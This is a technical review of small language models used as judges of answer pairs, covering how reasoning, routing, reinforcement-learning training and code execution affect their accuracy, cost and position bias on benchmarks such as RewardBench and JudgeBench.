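Because Qwen 3 can run with reasoning on or off, researchers can measure what reasoning adds without changing the model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench. Each model judged every pair of answers in both orders, with and without reasoning, using the same prompt.

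Reasoning helped the 4B model most on tasks where a judge has to check the answers carefully. On RewardBench's Reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code, its accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1%. On Chat Hard, which includes traps such as a well-written answer to a slightly different question, it rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. On ordinary chat, the model gained only one percentage point because it was already right 95% of the time.

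Reasoning also turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones. On Chat Hard, the 4B model judged 22.5% of items correctly only with reasoning and 4.0% correctly only without it. On mathematics and code, the figures were 16.6% and 1.7%.

Reasoning also helps in languages other than English. On a sample from M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of the benchmark, it raised the 4B model's average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%. Accuracy improved in all 23 languages, with the smallest gain in simplified Chinese (5 points) and the largest in Persian (13 points).

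Jayarao and colleagues estimate that judging with reasoning took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as judging without it, depending on the section. The increase is modest because reading the question and the two answers takes the same amount of computation in both modes, and this makes up about 80% of the total when reasoning is off. The computation for writing alone grew about four- to sevenfold. Waiting time can therefore grow by a larger factor than total computation, since a model reads many tokens in parallel but writes them one at a time.

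### Other ways to help a small judge

Jayarao and colleagues also tried four ways of improving the judge with reasoning switched off. They put up to seven examples with correct verdicts in the prompt, added a rubric (a list of criteria), supplied a reference answer written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or sampled several verdicts and combined them. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy in percent and its computation relative to the plain judge. The last two columns are averages over the four sections.

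| 4B judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Maths and code | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

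Combining repeated verdicts by vote tripled the compute and raised the score by less than a point. Voting removes random errors, but a judge that can't solve a problem tends to make the same mistake each time.

The seven examples require the most computation because the judge has to read seven extra questions and fourteen extra answers before every verdict. They added 4.5 points on average, less than half the gain from reasoning. Other small models may benefit less, since Biskupski and Kleber found that extra guidance such as examples helped most judges with at least 14 billion parameters but didn't help most smaller ones.

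Giving the judge a reference answer worked best of the four alternatives on average. However, the cost in the table doesn't include writing the reference, and paying for a larger model to answer every question cancels part of the saving from using a small judge.

The rubric beat reasoning on only one section, Safety, by 95.3% to 87.7%. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgments depend on a policy. Reasoning alone can show whether a sum is right, but not what a particular developer wants a chatbot to refuse. The rubrics stated the policy, for example by penalising refusals that repeat dangerous details.

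The rubrics also contained part of the answer. RewardBench's Safety section mixes harmful requests, which a chatbot should refuse, with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each group, stating whether the right behaviour was to refuse or to help. In ordinary use, the judge would have to decide that for itself, so a single rubric for all requests would probably help less. They don't report results for a judge that used both a rubric and reasoning, which might have done better than a judge with only one of them.

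### Consistency under misleading changes

To test for bias, Jayarao and colleagues changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict and measured how often the 4B model's verdict stayed the same. When they swapped the two answers, it stayed the same 83.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.3% with it. When another model padded the wrong answer with redundant sentences, the figures were 73.9% and 83.5%.

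The other tests added a sentence to the prompt. It might claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, attribute an answer to ChatGPT or a human expert, mention the author's gender or refugee status, or praise the author's work at an animal shelter. Reasoning raised average consistency by 2 to 5 points in these tests, though not in every section. On Chat Hard, labels such as "ChatGPT" changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning than without.

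The gain from reasoning on hard pairs looks larger when the judge has to pick the right answer in both orders than it does in the accuracy figures, which appear to be averages over the two orders. Subtracting half the flip rate from those figures, as for the audit, gives the position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders. For the 4B model on Chat Hard, this is about 46% without reasoning and 69% with it.

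Some of the inconsistency may come from random sampling, because Jayarao and colleagues ran the models at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7. They didn't test the 8B model, so it's unclear how much reasoning would reduce the strong position bias that Norman and colleagues found in it.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested larger models and found that most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without first writing an explanation. On hard comparisons, consistency fell sharply for Qwen3-30B but held steady or improved for top models such as DeepSeek-V3. Writing out the comparison may help weaker judges more because they can't work out as much without intermediate steps.

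### The size below which judging fails

A model that is too small judges poorly even with reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent for the three sizes of Qwen 3, first without and then with reasoning.

| Model | Chat Hard | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| 1.7B | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| 4B | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

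Even with reasoning, the 0.6B model scores below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety, which is worse than random guessing. Part of the reason is that it fails to state a verdict in the required format on 7% of Chat Hard items and 4% of Safety items. If these failures were scored as wrong answers, its accuracy on the remaining items is almost exactly 50% in both sections, so it is effectively guessing. The 4B model makes such format errors less than 0.1% of the time.

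How small a judge can be depends on the task and on whether the model reasons. The 1.7B model is no better than chance on Chat Hard without reasoning but clearly better with it. On mathematics and code, reasoning gives even the 0.6B model some ability to judge.

Results for the newer Qwen3.5 family are similar. Cao and colleagues tested its models on 11,765 pairs from 17 sources, most of them with preference labels. The 0.8B model agreed with the labels on 47.9% of pairs, the 2B model on 59.3%, the 4B model on 63.8% and the 9B model on 66.7%. Kimi K3, the largest judge in the study, reached 72.7%. It is about 700 times larger than the 4B model but scored only 9 points higher, a smaller gain than the 16 points between the 0.8B and 4B models.

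### Limits of the RewardBench results

Jayarao and colleagues didn't test a frontier judge, so their experiment shows that reasoning improves a small judge but doesn't show how close that judge comes to a frontier one. The 4B model averaged 89.7% with reasoning, a few points below the 94 to 96% that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored in the audit by Norman and colleagues. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different prompts and ways of averaging, and the audit allowed those three judges little or no reasoning.

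RewardBench is also a poor test of the remaining gap because it is now too easy for strong judges. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) says the benchmark is no longer relevant for recent top reward models, some of which score above 95%, and warns that flaws in its construction may bias the results.

A reward model can score high on RewardBench and still judge harder pairs poorly. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 93.1% on RewardBench but only 62.9% on JudgeBench for an 8B version of the reward model Skywork-Reward.

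### When reasoning helps, adds nothing or hurts

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to Qwen 3 8B and harder benchmarks, testing the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Their judges wrote a short explanation even with reasoning off, so the experiment compares a little reasoning with a lot.

Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy there. Zhang and colleagues also report overall accuracy and token use with reasoning on, relative to a judge with reasoning off.

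| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19 times |
| Qwen 3 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 times |
| Qwen 3 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 times |

These ratios are higher than the 1.5 to 2.5 times in the RewardBench study mainly because they count only the tokens a judge writes, which leaves out the large, fixed amount of computation needed to read the prompt. The ratio for the 4B model is in line with the four- to sevenfold increase that Jayarao and colleagues found for writing alone.

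Three of their examples show how the effect depends on the question. In one, a JudgeBench problem, the task was to count how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the correct count is 8. One of the two answers being judged missed the extra factor. Without reasoning, the judge noticed the error but still preferred that answer for its detailed explanation. With reasoning, the judge did the calculation and chose the other answer.

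Reasoning used extra tokens without changing the verdict when the difference between two answers was obvious. For example, one answer said that Mars looks red because of iron oxide, and the other said copper oxide. The judge picked the iron oxide answer both with and without reasoning.

In a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, switching reasoning on changed the judge's choice from the right answer to the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to reasoning that widens the scope of the evaluation and brings in irrelevant points. A lack of medical knowledge could also explain this one. With reasoning on, the judge confidently judged the wrong option correct, and longer reasoning can't supply a medical fact that the model never learned. With reasoning off, it chose the right answer partly because that answer was more detailed, so the correct choice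 may have been luck.

Small judges also seem to gain little from reasoning on legal questions. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, found that reasoning usually improved accuracy. But with Qwen 3 4B and 8B, switching it on raised accuracy for one and lowered it for the other, by less than two points each.

The judges in both Qwen 3 studies compared two answers at a time, so the results may not carry over to judging single answers. Wang and colleagues found that brief explanations often made scores less accurate. *SLMJury* (2026), by Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, found that small models trained to reason did relatively better at scoring conversations than at marking answers right or wrong.

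### Choosing which pairs get reasoning

If reasoning changes the outcome for only a minority of pairs, a judge could save most of the compute by reasoning only about those. Asking the model whether a pair needs reasoning doesn't identify them. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen 3, all three sizes answered yes more than 99% of the time.

They instead trained a router, a small separate network that decides before each verdict whether the judge should reason. For 40,000 training pairs, they ran the judge in both modes and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. An embedding model turned the question and the two answers into lists of numbers, and the router learned to predict from these which mode to use. They call the method RACER. Without its protection against changes in the data, the router's task is

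$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le C$$

Here $\pi$ is the router's policy, $r$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the number of tokens the verdict takes relative to one without reasoning. $C$ is the token budget, so with $C = 3$ the judge may use up to three times as many tokens on average as it would if it never reasoned.

During training, the algorithm puts a price $\lambda$ on cost, which rises when the router overspends and falls when it has budget to spare. The router then favours reasoning when

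$$\Delta r > \lambda\,\Delta c$$

that is, when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the price of the extra tokens. Suppose the price is 0.03 and reasoning would add 5 units of cost. Reasoning is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right verdict by more than 15 percentage points. A pair on which it would raise that chance from 60% to 80% qualifies, but one on which it would go from 95% to 96% does not.

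A router trained on one kind of question may fail on another. To reduce this risk, RACER gives wrong verdicts more weight than right ones during training, about 2.7 times as much at the setting used for the main tests. It can also give extra weight to examples that use more tokens, which makes the router less likely to exceed its budget. In a test where the new questions needed more tokens than the training questions, this version stayed within budget but was less accurate.

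Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem has a single best policy and that training converges to it. For a neural network like their router, the proof needs further assumptions about how closely each training step approximates the ideal one.

The clearest figures come from a test with two 8B models based on Llama 3.1, an ordinary chat model and one that DeepSeek trained to reason.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
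|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.0 |
| RACER, budget of 2 | 79.4% | 2.05 |
| RACER, budget of 3 | 80.9% | 2.89 |
| Random choice, budget of 3 | 76.1% | 3.15 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.12 |

With half the tokens, RACER comes within a point of the judge that always reasons. With 70% of them it does slightly better, because it skips reasoning on some of the pairs where reasoning would have led to the wrong verdict. Choosing pairs at random uses more tokens and is less accurate, so the gain comes from RACER's selection of pairs.

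The results for Qwen 3 were similar. With the 4B model, accuracy was 85.5% at a budget of 2 and 86.7% at a budget of 3, and it did not improve further at a budget of 4. In a separate comparison over the three benchmarks, RACER reached 85.8% with the 4B model, while RouteLLM, an earlier router, reached 84.7% at the same cost.

The real savings are smaller than these figures suggest, because the figures count only the judge's tokens and leave out the embedding model. In the main Qwen tests, the embedding model had 4 billion parameters, as many as the 4B judge. The Llama version also needs two 8B models in memory, whereas Qwen 3 can switch modes within one model.

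CAMEL, the method of Zhu and colleagues, avoids a separate router by using the judge's own confidence. The judge first names a winner in a single token, and the system compares the probabilities it gave to the two options, A and B:

$$c = \left|\log P(\text{A}) - \log P(\text{B})\right|$$

If this margin is at least 5, meaning that the judge gives one answer about 150 times the other's probability of being better, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge writes a reflection and decides again. To train it to change its verdict when needed, Zhu and colleagues used every pair twice, once with A and once with B as a forced first verdict, and rewarded only a correct final verdict.

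A 14B version of Qwen 3, which is larger than the small judges considered here, averaged 76.8% accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench with the quick verdict alone, 82.9% when it always reflected and 81.1% when it reflected only if unsure. Selective reflection therefore kept about 70% of the gain from always reflecting. On JudgeBench alone it kept about 60%, probably because a judge can be confidently wrong about a hard problem and so doesn't reflect on it.

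## J1, an 8B judge trained both to compare and to score

Qwen 3 is a general-purpose model that can judge when prompted. Developers can also train a small model specifically for judging. In 2023 and 2024, they usually did this by training it to reproduce a large model's scores or explanations for many answers.

### Judges that imitated larger models

JudgeLM, an early small judge, was trained on 100,000 examples that GPT-4 had scored. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 7B version of JudgeLM with other judges. JudgeLM-7B agreed with GPT-4 on 81% of JudgeLM's own test pairs. On PandaLM, a separate set with human labels, it agreed with people on 65% of the pairs, almost matching GPT-4's 66%. But Qwen2.5-7B, a later general-purpose model, reached 64% on PandaLM with no training as a judge.

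Imitation worked badly on harder material. Prometheus 2, a judge from 2024, learned from critiques written by a larger model. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested its 7B version on JudgeBench and measured a position-consistent accuracy of 24.9%, about what random guessing would achieve. GPT-4o scored 50.3%, even though the benchmark consists of questions that were difficult for GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues concluded in a 2024 paper that a fine-tuned judge, meaning an existing model with extra training on judging, is not a general substitute for GPT-4.

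Xu and colleagues also compared imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing small judge, on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to logic and mathematics questions. Teaching the judge to copy explanations from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its JudgeBench score from 49.1% to 42.9%. Reinforcement learning on the same pairs raised it to between 51% and 57% in most versions. Xu and colleagues suggest that copying failed because the teacher's ability limits the student and because the teacher's explanations differ too much from what the student would write itself.

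### How J1 learns to judge

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as judges. Reinforcement learning needs an automatic check on each attempt, which is hard to provide for open-ended requests such as writing a travel post.

They solved this by building pairs in which they already knew which answer was worse. About 17,000 of their 22,000 pairs began with a real user's request from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. A language model altered the request and then answered the altered version. Suppose a user asks for a three-day plan for Lisbon with small children, and the altered request leaves out the children. The resulting answer may be well written, but it answers the wrong request, so it counts as the worse one. The other 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, where the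 worse answer has a wrong result.

No person labelled any of these pairs, which makes the data cheap but limits what the judge can learn about taste. It learns to tell whether an answer fits the request and whether a result is right, but not whether people prefer a warmer tone or a shorter reply.

The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The judge reads a pair and writes five attempts, each with its own reasoning and verdict. An attempt earns a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. GRPO then compares each reward $R_i$ with the average $\bar{R}$ of its group, in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

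$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

If three of the five attempts are right, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right attempt gets a value of 0.82 and each wrong one gets −1.22. Training then makes the text of right attempts more likely and the text of wrong ones less likely. If all five attempts are right or all five are wrong, every value is zero and the pair contributes nothing to training. Training includes no examples of good reasoning, so the judge has to find reasoning that leads to right verdicts.

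Whitehouse and colleagues put every pair of answers into the training data in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer would still earn half the available reward, so they also tried a stricter rule, the consistency reward, which rewards the judge only if it picks the better answer in both orders.

The consistency reward made the 8B judge's verdicts depend less on the order of the answers, but it didn't make the judge more accurate. On the 12,700 pairs in the correctness part of PPE, the share of verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. The judge got 43.9% of pairs right in both orders, up from 39.1%, but it also got 27.4% wrong in both orders, up from 24.1%. Its average accuracy over the two orders stayed between 58 and 59%.

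The 8B judge that scores single answers learned from the same pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair and asked the judge to score each answer from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, without seeing the other. The judge earned the reward if the better answer got the higher score, so people didn't have to assign scores, which are harder to collect than choices. However, scores of 7 and 6 earn the same reward as scores of 2 and 1. Training therefore doesn't tie a score to a particular level of quality, and a 7 for one question may not mean the same as a 7 for another.

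Training took eight A100 data-centre graphics processors for the 8B judge and 64 for the 70B judge. Reasoning length settled at about 500 tokens per verdict for the pairwise judges and 300 to 400 for the pointwise judge. That is short for a reasoning model, since Qwen3.5-4B often needed more than Subramanian's limit of about 4,000 tokens.

### The 8B judge beside larger models

The table compares the pairwise J1 judges, trained without the consistency reward, with o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. FollowBenchEval is a set of 205 pairs that test whether a judge detects when an answer breaks one of several instructions. The JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval figures are position-consistent accuracy, on which random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

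| Judge | PPE | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 55.6% | 69.5% | 54.0% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| J1-8B | 59.8% | 85.7% | 73.4% | 42.0% | 48.3% |
| J1-70B | 69.6% | 93.3% | 82.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| o1-mini | 68.5% | 87.1% | 80.8% | 64.2% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 68.9% | 71.7% |

Training improved the 8B model on all five benchmarks, but it still trails o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on each of them. The claim that J1 beats o1-mini holds for the 70B judge, which does so on every benchmark except JudgeBench. The 70B judge beats DeepSeek-R1 only on RewardBench.

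A later version of *J1*, a poster at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, adds a 32B judge trained from Qwen 3. This judge beats DeepSeek-R1 on four of the five benchmarks, so the strongest claims for J1 are now about a model four times the size of the 8B judge. Much of the larger judge's strength came from Qwen 3 32B, which already scored 70.8% on JudgeBench before J1's training raised the score to only 71.4%.

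On the human preferences that make up half of the PPE score, J1-8B reached 60.3%, GPT-4o 67.1% and DeepSeek-R1 68.0%. The gap of about 7 points between J1-8B and GPT-4o is large given that guessing scores 50% and the best of these judges is only 18 points above that. The scores for J1-70B imply about 66% on this part, close to GPT-4o.

On the correctness part, J1-8B scored 70.0% in mathematics and 65.6% in general knowledge, but it was barely better than guessing in graduate-level science (53.2%), coding (53.1%) and following instructions (54.0%). ArmoRM, an 8B reward model that doesn't reason, did slightly better than J1-8B overall, at 61.2% against 59.2%. ArmoRM was trained on a million pairs, about 45 times as many as J1-8B, so J1's advantage at this size is that it needs little data.

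J1-8B comes closest to the large models on RewardBench, where it scored one point below GPT-4o's 86.7%. It beat GPT-4o on the Chat Hard section, by 80.3% to 76.1%. But RewardBench favors J1 in two ways. Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench scores to decide which version of each judge to keep. Chat Hard also includes well-written answers to a slightly different question, and they made most of their training pairs using answers of this kind. J1-8B gained 34 points on Chat Hard and only 9 on mathematics and code.

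A newer base model can matter more than training a model to judge. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, Qwen 3 4B, a general-purpose model with half as many parameters as J1-8B, averaged 89.7% on RewardBench with reasoning on, 4 points above J1-8B. On JudgeBench, Subramanian measured 84.0% for Qwen3.5-4B with each pair shown in one order, while J1-8B averaged about 57% over both orders. The prompts differed, but not enough to explain a gap of about 27 points.

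DeepSeek's small reasoning models again did poorly. Its version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on reasoning text from R1, scored 30.5% on JudgeBench, slightly below the ordinary Llama model and well below J1-8B.

### JudgeLRM and J4R

Two other groups trained small judges with GRPO in 2025. Chen and colleagues built JudgeLRM from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used JudgeLM's training data, so the labels still came from GPT-4, but the judge had to develop its own reasoning. It earned 2 points for agreeing with GPT-4 about which answer was better and lost 1.5 for disagreeing. It also earned smaller rewards for giving scores close to GPT-4's and for separating the two answers' scores by a clear margin.

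JudgeLRM-7B matched human judgments on 78.3% of the PandaLM pairs, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1 at 78.7%. The same Qwen model reached 73.6% when trained on the same data by imitation. JudgeLRM-7B did worse on harder pairs, scoring 33.7% in the JudgeBench test by Xu and colleagues, although some of its errors came from trouble with the required output format.

Training also had mixed effects on consistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports how often judges contradicted themselves when two similar answers swapped positions. The rate was lower for JudgeLRM-7B (64%) than for its base model (82%), but higher for JudgeLRM-3B (76%) than for its base model (69%).

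J4R, the 7B judge by Xu and colleagues, addresses position bias within GRPO. The judge makes 16 attempts at each pair in one order and 16 in the other. Each attempt's training value is the sum of two comparisons, one with all 32 attempts and one with the 16 in the same order. For example, the judge might be right in 14 of 16 attempts when the better answer comes first but in only 4 of 16 when it comes second. Ignoring a small reward for correct formatting, a right verdict then has a training value of 1.26 in the easy order and 2.61 in the hard one. Training therefore reinforces right verdicts more strongly in the order where the judge usually fails.

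J4R reached 56.9% on JudgeBench, higher than GPT-4o at 50.3% but far below OpenAI's o1 at 83.7% and DeepSeek-R1 at 74.9%. The specialised training lowered its agreement with the labels on HHH, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, from 83.3% to 77.8%.

### Does the 8B judge do better when it scores?

Whitehouse and colleagues trained pairwise and pointwise 8B judges on the same pairs, so their results allow a cleaner comparison than most. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge has a position-consistent accuracy of 57.7%, compared with 45.4% for the best pairwise judge, which was trained with the consistency reward. The researchers conclude that pointwise scoring protects better against position bias.

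Most of this gap comes from the counting method. The pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so its scores can't depend on the order of the answers, but they can be equal. A tie counts as a failure for the pointwise judge, just as a flip does for the pairwise judge. The table shows many more flips for the pairwise judge than ties for the pointwise judge. In the last column, a flip or a tie earns half a point, the average score from tossing a coin on those pairs.

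| 8B judge and benchmark | Right | Wrong | Flip or tie | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, JudgeBench | 45.4% | 28.6% | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| Pointwise, JudgeBench | 57.7% | 34.3% | 8.0% | 61.7% |
| Pairwise, PPE correctness | 43.9% | 27.4% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| Pointwise, PPE correctness | 53.8% | 36.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |

With half credit, the gap on JudgeBench shrinks from 12.3 points to 3.3, which is too small to mean much with 350 pairs. On PPE, which has a much larger sample, the 9.9-point gap almost disappears. The pointwise judge gives a verdict on more pairs, so it gets more right and more wrong.

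Random guessing would also produce a gap like this. A pointwise judge that assigns random scores and ties on 8% of pairs gets 46% right, while a pairwise judge that guesses gets 25%. The pairwise judge's 45.4% is therefore about 20 points above chance, and the pointwise judge's 57.7% is about 12 points above.

The choice between the two judges therefore depends on what happens to uncertain pairs. Someone who runs the pairwise judge in both orders can see when its verdict flips and pass those pairs to a stronger judge. On JudgeBench, this leaves verdicts on 74% of the pairs, and 61% of those verdicts are right. The pointwise judge, also with two runs per pair, gives verdicts on 92% of the pairs, and 63% of those are right. Its verdicts are about as reliable on JudgeBench but slightly less reliable on PPE, at 59% compared with 62%.

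Much of the pointwise judge's gain from training came from giving fewer ties. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave both answers the same score on 26.9% of the JudgeBench pairs. Training cut this to 8.0%. Of that 18.9-point drop, 11.4 points became correct verdicts and 7.5 became wrong ones, so the judge was right on only about 60% of the additional pairs it decided. If ties earn half credit, its score rose by just about 2 points, from 59.8% to 61.7%.

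At 70B, scoring no longer has an advantage. Both kinds of judge have a position-consistent accuracy of 60.0% on JudgeBench, and with half credit the pairwise judge is slightly ahead on both benchmarks. This fits what Wang, Zhang and Choi found earlier: GPT-4o did better when it compared answers, and Llama-3.1-8B did better when it scored them. TIR-Judge, a family of small judges that run code to check answers, also has pairwise and pointwise versions.

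Scoring each answer 32 times and averaging the results raised the 8B pointwise judge from 53.8% to 60.7% on PPE correctness and from 54.9% to 60.1% on human preferences. Some of this gain comes from breaking ties. On human preferences, averaging only brought it about level with the pairwise judge, which scored 60.3% with one verdict per pair.

### Problems that remain when a judge scores answers singly

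A judge that scores answers one at a time can still contradict those scores when it compares the same answers in pairs. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models to do both, scoring from 1 to 5, with 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and another chatbot test. They counted a conflict whenever the scores and the comparison favored different answers, or when only one of the two methods produced a tie.

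Llama-3.1-8B contradicted itself in this way on 29.7% of pairs and GPT-4o on 28.0%. Within the Llama family, the rate fell with size, from 36.7% for a 3B model to 23.3% for a 70B one. The rate was highest, at 58.8%, for the version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Wang and colleagues suspect that heavy training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. Unstable comparisons could also explain part of the result, because the experiment counted a verdict as a tie if it flipped when the answers were swapped.

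Coarse scales cause some of these conflicts. If a judge slightly favors one answer, a five-point scale may still force it to give both a 4. Using a 100-point scale lowered Llama-3.1-8B's conflict rate from 29.7% to 24.5%. Keeping the five-point scale but averaging over the model's probabilities for each score lowered it to 26.1%. Doing both lowered it to 23.8%, which removed about a fifth of the conflicts. In the rest, comparing and scoring seem to produce different judgments of the same answers.

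*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found even more disagreement. Its test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy part, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard part, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and are much closer in quality. Each judge scored every answer twice, and the paper measured how often the average scores agreed with the judge's choice between two answers.

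| Judge | Agreement, easy part | Agreement, hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.5% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% |

On the easy part, the two small judges agree with themselves less often than the two large ones. On the hard part, the large judges also do badly, so using a larger judge doesn't solve the problem. Ties probably lower all the figures for the hard part, since a judge may give two good answers the same score. Self-agreement is also a poor measure of quality. Llama-3.1-8B comes close to GPT-5-Chat on this measure, but it changed its choice on 57% of the hard pairs when the answers swapped places, more than any of the other 12 judges.

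The SAGE researchers suggest that a judge's criteria shift with the answers it sees. When they had the judge write criteria once for each question and reuse them for every pair, contradictions between its verdicts in the two answer orders fell by 16%. Pointwise J1 could have the same problem, because it is prompted to write new criteria for each answer. A fixed rubric would prevent that, but rubrics have their own order effects.

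Many rubrics describe what each score means, from 1 for a poor answer to 5 for an excellent one. The judge then chooses from a list, and an option's position can affect whether the judge chooses it. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* by showing each rubric in ten orders, so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-oss 20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first option 28% of the time and the last 17%.

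The smallest judge tested was Qwen3.5-9B, which is slightly larger than the small judges considered here and was run without reasoning. Its preference for particular positions was mild, at 21% for the first option and 24% for the last. It was much more sensitive to the order of criteria when one prompt asked for several scores, such as coherence, fluency and relevance. Moving a criterion within the list changed the criterion's average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest shift for any of the six judges.

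Shifts like these can change which answer wins. When the researchers compared rankings from the usual order of score options with rankings averaged over ten orders, a different answer came first for 15 to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes may come from broken ties rather than bias. Repeating the usual order gives almost the same whole-number score every time, so answers often tie for first place, and averaging over several orders breaks the ties.

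J1's pointwise prompt avoids both kinds of order effect because it asks for one overall score and doesn't list the options. Anyone who needs a detailed rubric can shuffle it instead. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three random orders gave about two thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five orders gave about 85%. Repeating a single order ten times gave only 8%, and telling the judge to ignore the order barely changed the bias.

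## TIR-Judge, small judges that run code to check answers

J1 does all its checking in words, and a small model often makes mistakes when it counts or calculates that way. TIR-Judge (short for tool-integrated reasoning judge) can write a short Python program, run it and use the result before giving a verdict. Ran Xu and colleagues at Emory University and Google built it from Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and presented it in October 2025 in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*.

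In one TIR-Judge example, a user asks for a letter to a friend who has moved away, written entirely in capitals and containing at least 40 Os. Answer A meets both conditions. Answer B has enough Os but includes lower-case words such as "remember".

The untrained Qwen 3 8B counts the Os phrase by phrase. It counts one in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and adds its subtotals for answer A to 23 instead of 26. For answer B it gets 20. It judges that both answers have too few Os, wrongly describes B as all in capitals, and chooses B, partly because it treats 20 as greater than 23.

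The trained 8B judge writes a few lines of code that count the capital Os and check for lower-case letters by comparing each answer with an upper-case copy of itself. The program finds 58 Os in A, and 60 Os and some lower-case letters in B, so the judge chooses A. Counting letters is hard for a language model because it reads text as tokens, most of which span several letters, while a program works on the letters themselves.

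### The reward and the training cycle

At each step $k$, TIR-Judge writes reasoning $r_k$ and a program $c_k$, and the Python interpreter $I$ returns the output $o_k = I(c_k)$. This output becomes part of the text the judge reads at the next step. If a program crashes, the judge gets only the last line of the error message, which saves space.

The reward for each attempt has three parts:

$$R = R_c \times \left(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\right)$$

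$R_c$ is 1 if the verdict is right. $R_t$ is 1 if every program runs without errors and the judge runs no more than three. $R_f$ is 1 if the output follows the required format. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when both conditions in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise. A right verdict therefore earns 1 if the judge meets both the code and format requirements and 0.1 otherwise, while a wrong verdict always earns 0. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, $R_f$ is also 0 if the judge runs any code, which discourages unnecessary programs.

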